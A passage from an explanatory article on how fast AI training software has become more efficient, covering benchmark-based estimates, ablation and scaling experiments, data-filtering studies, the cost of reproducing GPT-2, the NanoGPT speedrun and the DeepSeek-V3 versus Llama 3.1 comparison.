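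Such cases explain only part of the result. When Scher left out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another model known for using a lot of compute, the weighted average fell only from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. He also compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year.

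The lines measure how quickly developers can repeat what another company has already done, sometimes by distilling its model. Scher deliberately kept distilled models because later developers do have this advantage. That choice is right for estimating how quickly an ordinary laboratory could match today's best model, but it inflates software's share of the credit relative to compute, because the compute behind the larger model isn't counted. Later developers are also more likely to have trained their models with these benchmarks in mind, and newer models often do more computation for each answer. Scher's overall guess for the rate of catching up was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. A critic who raised several of these objections agreed with him that threefold was too low.

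*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale, excluding models known to be distilled. It assumes that, with fixed software, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, and it counts any further gain as software progress. It estimates this progress at sixfold a year, with intervals from 2 to 50 for different model families. But it bases the number of points per tenfold increase on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. Fitting lines to the same scores gives about tenfold a year.

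### Reasoning training

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. The effect of this training was large enough to estimate separately, as Anson Ho and Arden Berg did in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025).

Researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier GPT models against their pretraining compute. They then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by the compute used for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The ratio was about nine on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Two mathematics tests gave similar results, as did a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though estimates for that comparison ranged from 1 to 100. Overall, they estimated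 that reasoning training improved scores about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, while probably adding less than 20% to the training compute.

Reasoning models achieve this saving partly by moving computation from training to inference. Extended reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. By Ho and Berg's rough calculation, the training and the longer answers contributed about equally to the gain. Reasoning helped a great deal in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers during training, but hardly at all in creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken. It made essentially no difference on about a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined.

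### Ho's review of the estimates

In February 2026 Ho reviewed this literature, including the problems with his own earlier work, in a newsletter for Epoch AI. Whitfill had found a bug in the 2024 code. The bug had little effect, but a recalculation with updated data widened the confidence interval to 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The table converts the halving times above into yearly factors.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Stated range |
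|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Image recognition, fitted formula | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3×, later 1.5–64× |
| Many benchmarks on one scale | 6× | 2–50× |
| Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200×, around a guess of 20× |
| Ho's overall guess, all training | 10× | 2–50× |

Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and would not confidently commit to any one figure. He still thought progress of several-fold a year was likely, because quite different methods all gave similar results. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. From this and other GPT models, he estimated a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

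Ho himself found the implications of a tenfold annual rate odd. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so its software should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. He suggests that most of the difference comes from better training data, on which companies now spend billions of dollars, and from improvements that depend on scale.

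The rate may also have risen since the period these estimates cover. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capability index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though the earliest scores are very uncertain. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from an outside investigation of Anthropic that AI had probably already doubled the company's pace of progress. If so, rates from 2025 and earlier understate the current rate.

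### Software's share of the growth

To turn a yearly rate into a share, one also needs the growth of training compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives about fourfold a year for the largest training runs of the past decade. With a slightly more precise 4.1-fold, and with s for the yearly gain in software efficiency,

software's share = log s ÷ (log s + log 4.1)

| Software gain per year | Basis | Software's share |
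|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | Controlled training experiments | 24% |
| 2× | Low end of Ho's 2026 interval | 33% |
| 2.8× | Halving every eight months | 42% |
| 10× | Ho's 2026 guess | 62% |
| 50× | High end of Ho's 2026 interval | 73% |

Software contributes more than half whenever its yearly gain exceeds the 4.1-fold growth of compute, and the plausible rates fall both above and below that figure. The shares vary less than the rates because they are calculated from logarithms, which compress large differences. The software gain rises 32-fold from the first row to the last, while its share only triples.

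Recent publications disagree about whether software's share of progress is more or less than half. *From AGI to ASI* cites a software gain of about sixfold a year, which with fourfold compute growth makes software's share 56%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives fivefold growth in compute and a two- to sixfold gain in efficiency, for a share between 30% and 53%. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* puts the gains at 6.3-fold for software and 4.5-fold for compute, for a share of 55%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still relies partly on the older halving times of 8.4 and nine months, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, quotes the entire range from 3 to 60.

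Software's share of progress also depends on what developers spend. If compute grew only twofold a year while software kept improving 2.8-fold, software's share would rise from 42% to 60%. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher not involved in Ho and colleagues' work, told MIT CSAIL in 2024 that he expected compute to account for most of the progress as long as budgets grew at least fourfold a year, but thought algorithms could contribute more than compute if investment slowed.

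## Controlled training experiments

Researchers can separate the effects of better methods from those of more compute by training models that differ in only one respect. In an ablation, they remove one improvement from a modern design, retrain the model and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. A scaling experiment repeats the comparison at many sizes to measure how this difference changes as training runs get larger.

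Gundlach and colleagues, a team based mostly at MIT, used both methods to look for the individual causes of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

### Removing one improvement at a time

For the ablations, Gundlach and colleagues used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about a fifty-thousandth of GPT-3's size. They swapped components for older alternatives one at a time and tried several learning rates, which set how far each training step shifts the parameters, for each version. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved.

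| Component | Purpose | Newer and older version | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization, position | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | Before or after each layer's main step | 1.87× |
| Optimizer | Turns measured errors into changes to the parameters | AdamW or SGD | 1.67× |
| Position encoding | Tells the model where each token is in the text | Rotary or sinusoidal | 1.44× |
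| Activation function | Transforms numbers between matrix multiplications | SwiGLU or GeLU | 1.17× |
| Normalization, type | As above | RMSNorm or LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the learning rate during training | Cosine or older schedules | under 1.05× |

Estimates of total progress often multiply such savings. To test this, the team built a "Retro Transformer" with the older activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule. If the separate savings multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro version, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. From an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the measured saving was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold saving expected from multiplication.

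Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a design are adapted to one another. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so a test that swaps only the engine exaggerates how much engines have improved. The figures also depend on the method of analysis. When the team uses individual training curves instead of lines fitted to many runs, 1.33 becomes 2.7 and 7.9 becomes 5.9.

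The team did not test mixture-of-experts designs, better data or better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens). It used other publications to estimate their savings at about 2-fold, 3-fold and 1.6-fold, respectively. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76, which is 1/290 of 22,000.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, ran similar tests on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together made the smaller model 3.48 times as efficient, close to the product of their separate gains, but the larger one only 1.80 times as efficient. Two changes to the attention step hurt the smaller model more than the larger one. Sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens, roughly halved the smaller model's efficiency but left the larger one's almost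 unchanged. Multi-query attention, in which all heads share one set of keys and values, had 0.67 times the baseline's efficiency in the smaller model and 0.93 times in the larger one.

Sanderson and colleagues call the first group "compute-independent", because it helps at both sizes, and the second "compute-dependent". But the first group's combined saving fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, so the name fits poorly. However, two sizes so close together can't establish a trend, and the training runs were about a twelfth as long as the full-size version of the model needs.

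### The Transformer's growing lead

If small improvements add up to so little, the missing gains may come from improvements that save more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. They assumed that no model can get the loss below 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable. The loss above that floor fell with compute, C, along these power laws:

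LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Retro Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

Modern Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The exponent determines how quickly extra compute lowers the loss. It is nearly the same for the two Transformers, so the changes made since 2017 reduce the compute needed by a roughly constant factor at every scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

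The extrapolated factor is about 77 at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared. Sanderson and colleagues estimated a factor of 20 to 50 from the translation results in the original Transformer paper. The best earlier English-to-French system had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, and a small Transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10¹⁸.

On a graph with logarithmic scales, power laws are straight lines. The lines for the LSTM and the Retro Transformer cross at about 3 × 10¹² operations, well below the range of the experiments, and move apart to the right of that point. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer:

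LSTM compute ÷ Transformer compute ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ × (Transformer compute)^0.328

Suppose a laboratory trains the same Transformer four times, each time with 100 times as much compute as the last, and develops no new algorithms between runs. The table shows how many times the laboratory's compute each of two older methods would need to match each model.

| Laboratory's compute | LSTM | Same Transformer design |
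|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 14× | 1× |
| 10¹⁸ | 62× | 1× |
| 10²⁰ | 280× | 1× |
| 10²² | 1,300× | 1× |

Software efficiency rose more than 90-fold over the series relative to the LSTM, but it didn't rise relative to an ordinary (dense) Transformer.

Because later models usually have more compute, this effect can look like a steady supply of new ideas in statistical estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, assumes that software progress adds the same number of points at every level of compute, but notes that the true gain might be larger for bigger budgets. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how smaller developers catch up with larger ones, treats a change of exponent as equivalent to faster growth in compute. By the formulas above, a 100-fold increase in compute improves a Transformer as much as a 450-fold increase improves an LSTM.

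### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

Developers can also gain efficiency by changing how they divide the same compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many training tokens.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, from DeepMind, overturned this advice in 2022 with more than 400 training runs. It found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a tenfold increase in compute calls for about 3.2 times as many of each. To test this, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on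 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests and scored more than seven percentage points higher on the MMLU exam.

Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong because of how they treated small models. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the old result and then removed its errors one by one. They tracked the exponent with which the best model size grows with compute, which is 0.5 if parameters and tokens grow equally:

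1. With the original method, the exponent was about 0.84.
2. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the cost of the network's last layer, which is a large part of the total in small models. Counting it lowered the exponent to 0.71.
3. They had raised the learning rate gradually over a warmup period that was too long for small models. A shorter warmup gave 0.60.
4. Reducing the learning rate towards the end of each run, which DeepMind had thought was the main issue, lowered the exponent only to 0.57.
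5. Tuning the optimizer's settings separately for each model size gave 0.50.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also found, using two-layer Transformers, that much of the disagreement comes from which parameters are counted. Other researchers have confirmed the equal-growth rule, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), though the best number of tokens per parameter may be lower with better text.

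Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the correction saves, assuming that DeepMind's fitted formula for the loss is exactly true. With 1.3 × 10²² operations, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, for a loss of 2.22. The formula's best choice is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, for a loss of 2.12. Following the formula, a model could reach a loss of 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute.

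The saving grows with scale, from almost nothing at 10¹⁹ operations to about sevenfold at 10²³ and about 18-fold at 10²⁴. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

### The extrapolation to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate of the compute used to train a typical notable model in 2023. At that level, the gain over an LSTM breaks down as follows, with shares measured on a logarithmic scale.

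| Change | Gain | Share | Depends on scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% | Yes |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% | Yes |
| Other design changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% | Assumed not |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% | 88% |

The total of 3,360-fold is equivalent to 2.1-fold progress a year between 2012 and 2023, compared with 2.8-fold for Ho and colleagues. It is smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenizers and many small improvements may account for the gap, or the extrapolation may be inaccurate.

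Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain from software at 10¹⁶ operations is perhaps only 20-fold. Moore's law gives a factor of 32 over ten years, so hardware may have improved more than software for someone training very small models.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The estimate changed between versions of the paper. The abstract Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026 gives 6,930 rather than 3,360, though the share that depends on scale is almost the same.

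Such changes are unsurprising, because the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments used only about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the extrapolation goes to 65,000 times that. Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860, a range that includes Ho and colleagues' figure. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every version of this test, so that finding is much more secure than the total.

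Poor tuning could bias the slopes themselves, as Kaplan's error shows. When Porian and colleagues corrected the warmup and optimizer settings, the loss fell considerably for small models but only slightly for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues' exponent for Transformers agrees with the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found, but there is little published work on LSTM scaling for comparison. To make the comparison fairer to the LSTM, Gundlach's team tuned the learning rate across sizes for both designs, chose a one-layer LSTM after finding that two layers did worse, and turned off dropout, a method of preventing overfitting, because it harmed the results.

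The xLSTM, a modernized LSTM, doesn't have the same disadvantage. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with dense Transformers in 672 training runs, using models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute across the whole range. Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, is one of the researchers, and several of them work for NXAI, which publishes the xLSTM's code.

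The xLSTM could not have existed in its present form in 2012, because it borrows the Transformer's pattern of alternating layers and has a redesigned memory that allows training to process many tokens in parallel. Beck and colleagues' result therefore doesn't contradict the measured gap between the old LSTM and the Transformer. It suggests that the gap comes from the old design as a whole, and that a network can scale well without attention.

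Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by a constant factor of two, which may be too low. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at Ant Group and found that the saving grows with compute, to more than sevenfold at 10²² operations. As a check, they trained a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token. It matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. Replacing two with seven would raise the 2023 total to about 11,800. But Tian and colleagues tested a design with many small experts, which few models had in 2023, and earlier research found that the advantage of mixture of experts shrinks in very large models.

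Some improvements lose value with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten optimizers. The best newer ones were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW in models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion. Developers who test ideas only on small models may therefore adopt some that hardly matter at full size and reject others that would have helped.

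### Data against model recipes

Gundlach and colleagues kept the training text fixed, so their experiments can't measure what better data contributed. In an experiment published in September 2026, researchers varied both the text and the model recipe, which covered the design, optimizer and training settings. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered with a trained classifier.

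The researchers trained a model for each combination in a seven-by-seven grid, using 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations per model. For some combinations, they also varied the compute from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. Losses on different collections of text aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold compared with the oldest (1.51-fold a year), and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold (1.24-fold a year). Together they reduced it about 15-fold over the six years (1.57-fold a year). As in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, multiplying the separate savings overstates the combined saving, in this case giving 44-fold. The effects on benchmark scores, however, were mostly additive. A statistical model with no interaction between data and recipe accounted for 88% of the variation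 in scores across the grid.

The researchers gave several reasons why these small models may not represent large ones:

- A small model has little capacity, so it gains more from careful selection of what it reads. A large one can absorb useful information from poor text.
- Much research on model design has aimed to make large training runs possible at all, by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A small run doesn't have these problems, so the saving doesn't appear.
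- Strict filtering leaves less text. A large training run would have to read it dozens of times, which works less well than reading more varied text of lower average quality.

The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse on these tests of general English than models trained on the older OpenWebText. They might have done better on programming tests. The experiment also used one tokenizer throughout and did not count savings in inference.

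In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) provide direct evidence that filtering matters less at scale. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter kept about 2% of the text. Models trained on the unfiltered sample did worst when compute was low, but did best when they had at least 330 million parameters and made enough passes through the text.

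Large models even learned from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. Such documents still show which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". From runs at several scales, Mohri and colleagues predict that, at about 10³⁰ operations, an unfiltered collection of 240 trillion tokens could produce a better model than data selected by one standard filter. That is thousands of times more computation than the largest current training runs use, so filtering should still help for some time. But a 12-fold gain at 10¹⁹ operations is a poor guide to how much computation the same data would save a leading laboratory.

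### If compute stopped growing

Forecasters care about scale dependence partly because regulation or shortages of power or chips might stop compute from growing. AI systems might also begin to improve their own software faster than anyone can build data centres. In either case, progress would depend on what better software can do with roughly the present hardware.

Scale dependence suggests that such progress would be slower than past rates imply. If most of the measured gain came from running a few inventions at ever larger scales, that gain would stop when the scale stopped rising. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Software efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing at its historical rate, but about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations.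 Nearly all of the gain at fixed compute came from the switch to the Transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly estimates that changes to the core learning method since 2018 have added perhaps a tenfold gain on top of the Transformer's.

Fixed compute could also make new inventions harder to find. Josephson, who worked on the experiments with Sanderson, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the value of the largest advances can be seen only in large tests. He guesses that these advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer and fewer experiments can be as large as the leading training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of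 H100s, far more compute than the same researchers had a few years ago.

That reply also weakens the case for a slowdown. If compute stopped growing now, laboratories could still use their existing machines to test many ideas that nobody could have tested in 2017. Forethought argues that each new level of compute may open up its own useful algorithms, in which case the number found at 10¹⁸ operations is weak evidence of how many remain at 10²⁷. Scale dependence could therefore be a reason to expect either slower or faster progress at fixed compute.

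Some progress doesn't need growing compute. Efficiency still improved 1.57-fold a year in the September 2026 grid, which held compute fixed. That rate doubles efficiency every 18 months, and most of the improvement came from data. But most of the data gains came from better selection of text from the same web archive, and such gains can't continue indefinitely. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware would slow progress without stopping it, which fits both sets of results.

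The same uncertainty affects proposals to regulate AI by limiting the size of training runs. Forethought notes that a fixed limit would stay effective longer if software gains at that scale are smaller than the usual threefold a year. But a plan that lets compute grow while holding back algorithmic research would work less well, because larger runs make good algorithms easier to notice. For example, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale.

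All these experiments concern pretraining. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale too, since a model must already be able to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes. Nobody has yet published a clean measurement of how reinforcement learning's compute-equivalent gain changes with training compute.

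## Cheaper repeats of earlier AI results

The cost of repeating an old result reflects the combined savings from hardware, algorithms and data. It is a fair measure of progress only if the new model is as capable as the old one, not just better prepared for the same test.

### GPT-2 for $73

In 2019 OpenAI trained the largest version of its language model GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, puts the cost at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. In January 2026 his own program, nanochat, took 3.04 hours on eight H100s to train a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on CORE, which combines 22 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. At $24 an hour for all eight H100s, that cost $73, about 600 times less. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), calculates that the cost fell 2.5-fold per year.

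The record training time has since fallen further. Training with 8-bit numbers and larger batches of text cut it to 2.76 hours in early February. In March, switching to another collection of text, Nvidia's ClimbMix, cut it to 2.02 hours, so better-chosen data alone made training 1.37 times as fast. The newest figure, 1.65 hours in June 2026, comes only from *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (lzwjava, 2026), an AI-generated summary of a hobbyist's training run. If it is right, the cost at the same rental price is about $40 and has fallen about 1,100-fold since 2019.

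In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the researcher Steven Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown of the original factor of 600. He offers the numbers as a plausibility check and says he has no experience training language models. The shares below are on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% | Compare the rental price and peak speed of the two machines |
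| Learning algorithms | 5 | 25% | Train the old and new designs on the same text |
| Tuning for the hardware | 2.5 | 14% | Time old and new code for the same network on one machine |
| Data | 8 | 33% | Train one design on the old and new text |

Byrnes took the hardware factor from a general trend of 30% a year, and the rental prices and peak speeds of the two machines give almost the same figure. A TPU v3 device, which has four chips, has a peak speed of about 420 trillion FLOP/s, so a dollar an hour rented about 52 trillion FLOP/s in 2019. An H100 at $3 an hour provides 330 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s for each dollar an hour, 6.3 times as much. That leaves a factor of 94 for everything else, compared with 100 in Byrnes's division.

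The same method gives a rough check on the tuning factor. At peak speed, OpenAI's machines could have done 8.1 × 10²¹ operations in 168 hours. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training took 9 × 10²⁰ operations if GPT-2 read 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI's estimate, which assumes 20 passes through the training text, is 1.9 × 10²¹. OpenAI's program therefore ran at 11% to 24% of peak speed. If nanochat reaches 40%, tuning contributed a factor of 1.7 to 3.6, and algorithms and data together contributed 26 to 55. Byrnes's guesses of 2.5 for tuning and 40 for algorithms and data fall within these ranges.

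Hans Gundlach, who led the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers, did a similar calculation for a repeat of GPT-2 that cost Karpathy $672 in 2024. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* attributes a factor of about 11 to hardware and only 2.25 to tuning. But the calculation uses an H100 speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, the chip's peak for 8-bit numbers. Using the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion lowers the hardware factor to 5.5 and leaves 4.5 for tuning. Gundlach warns that the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four in any case.

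Separating algorithms from data is harder because OpenAI used its text inefficiently. By most estimates, it trained GPT-2 on the same collection at least ten times over, while Karpathy trained his models on fresh text. His 2024 model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a passage, after fewer than 30 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Gundlach suspects that OpenAI could have used far fewer tokens by collecting more text of the same quality and training on it once. He estimates that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, gives perhaps a two- to fourfold gain. Byrnes's factor of eight for data probably includes some of the gain from not repeating text. His factors for algorithms and data may also overlap, as the savings did in the grid experiment of September 2026.

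The training data involve some distillation and some targeting of the test. Nanochat's January model was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages picked for their educational value by a classifier trained on ratings from Llama 3 70B, a much larger model. Nvidia built ClimbMix by searching for the mixture of topics that gave small trial models the best benchmark scores. Such text suits a test of knowledge and reasoning like CORE. The saving over GPT-2 could be much smaller on a task far from school subjects, such as predicting casual conversation.

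### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model of about 124 million parameters as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The rules in Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2025), the contest's code repository, allow changes to the network, the optimizer and the batch size, but not to the stream of training text. Contestants must also repeat the run enough times to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target.

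The starting point in May 2024 was another of Karpathy's programs, which took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and brought the time down to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. In June an automated research system lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, as Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports. These are some of the larger early steps, with one small one for comparison:

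| Change | Minutes before | Minutes after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better learning rate, rotary position encoding | 45 | 31.4 | 1.43× |
| Muon optimizer | 31.4 | 24.9 | 1.26× |
| New activation function, normalization in the attention step, other design changes | 22.3 | 15.2 | 1.47× |
| Newer version of PyTorch | 13.1 | 12.0 | 1.09× |
| Extra connections between layers, training adjustments | 10.8 | 8.2 | 1.32× |
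| Attention limited to nearby tokens (FlexAttention) | 7.2 | 5.0 | 1.43× |

Muon is an optimizer that came out of the contest. Ordinary optimizers often change a matrix of parameters strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. Muon makes the change about equally strong in every direction, which lets the model learn as much from about a third less text, with under 2% more running time. Developers have since used Muon to train far larger models, including Kimi K2.

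Gundlach had the AI model Claude sort the records by type and found that changes to the network's architecture contributed most. METR, also with Claude's help, sorted them by origin. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing ideas gave 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest gave 1.6-fold, so most of the speedup came from catching up with published research. Gundlach spreads the total 31-fold gain over the seven years since GPT-2, because the starting program was close to a 2019 design. This gives 1.6-fold a year, compared with 6.5-fold a year over the 22 months in which the gain was made. Including the better use of data since GPT-2 would raise the 1.6-fold rate to about 2.2-fold.

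### Saving operations and saving time

Nearly all of the speedrun's gain came from doing fewer operations rather than doing the same operations faster. When the record reached three minutes, training was 15 times as fast as at the start and used 14 times fewer tokens (0.73 billion instead of 10 billion). Gundlach estimates that faster execution contributed a factor of only 1.1 over the contest's whole history.

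The starting program already used FlashAttention and other fast code, so faster execution could add little. Execution matters much more when the starting point is older. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that software has made training a model to GPT-2's level 707 times as fast on the same hardware since 2019. He and Gundlach agree that the number of operations needed fell 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years. Faster execution must then account for the remaining 17- to 26-fold. Part of that comes from replacing 32-bit numbers with 16-bit ones, which is faster only because chip designers added units for them. This gain can be classified as either hardware or software, but counting it as both is wrong.

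The savings shrink somewhat in larger models. In October 2024 the contest's code was about three and a half times as fast as the starting program. Jordan scaled that code up to 1.5 billion parameters, where it matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233. Doing the same with Karpathy's program cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. In January 2025 the speedup was 15-fold for the small model and 12-fold for one with 350 million parameters. Jordan expects some of the tricks not to work at larger scales, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network.

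None of these costs include the research that made the runs cheaper. METR (2026) later interviewed two of the speedrun's most active contributors and estimated that each further 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. Going from 3.4 minutes in January 2025 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026 took the equivalent of 87 such speedups, or about $220,000 of labor. At $24 an hour for the machine, that labor cut the price of one training run from $1.36 to $0.57. METR stresses that its figures are very uncertain, but the research clearly cost much more than a single run.

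### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

Meta used 30.84 million GPU hours on Nvidia H100s for the final training run of Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which scored about as well as Llama 3.1 405B or better on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek published. Its final run took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made to comply with US export controls. Josephson presents this 11-fold reduction in GPU hours as evidence that algorithms can make up for limited hardware, and lists a mixture-of-experts design, a compressed KV cache and low-precision arithmetic as causes.

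The mixture-of-experts design explains nearly all of the difference in chip time between training DeepSeek-V3 and training Llama. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, or 11 times as many. The two models read similar amounts of text, 14.8 and 15.6 trillion tokens. By these figures, both companies got about the same useful speed from each chip, 330 to 340 trillion operations per second. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high, so its tuning seems to have done little more than make up for the slower links between its chips and the more complicated design.

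This comparison is weak evidence about the yearly rate of progress. Mixture-of-experts models had existed for years, and Meta had chosen a conventional design because it was easier to train reliably. DeepSeek's saving would have been smaller if measured against a more economical model from mid-2024.

Distillation played some part. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to write examples for V3's post-training, and the hours for V3 do not include R1's training. These examples could explain part of V3's strength in mathematics and programming, where R1's worked solutions help most. They are less likely to explain the general knowledge V3 gained in pretraining, which took more than 95% of the hours. But the web pages in V3's pretraining data may have included answers written by other companies' models, and nobody outside DeepSeek can measure how much those answers helped.

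### gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3

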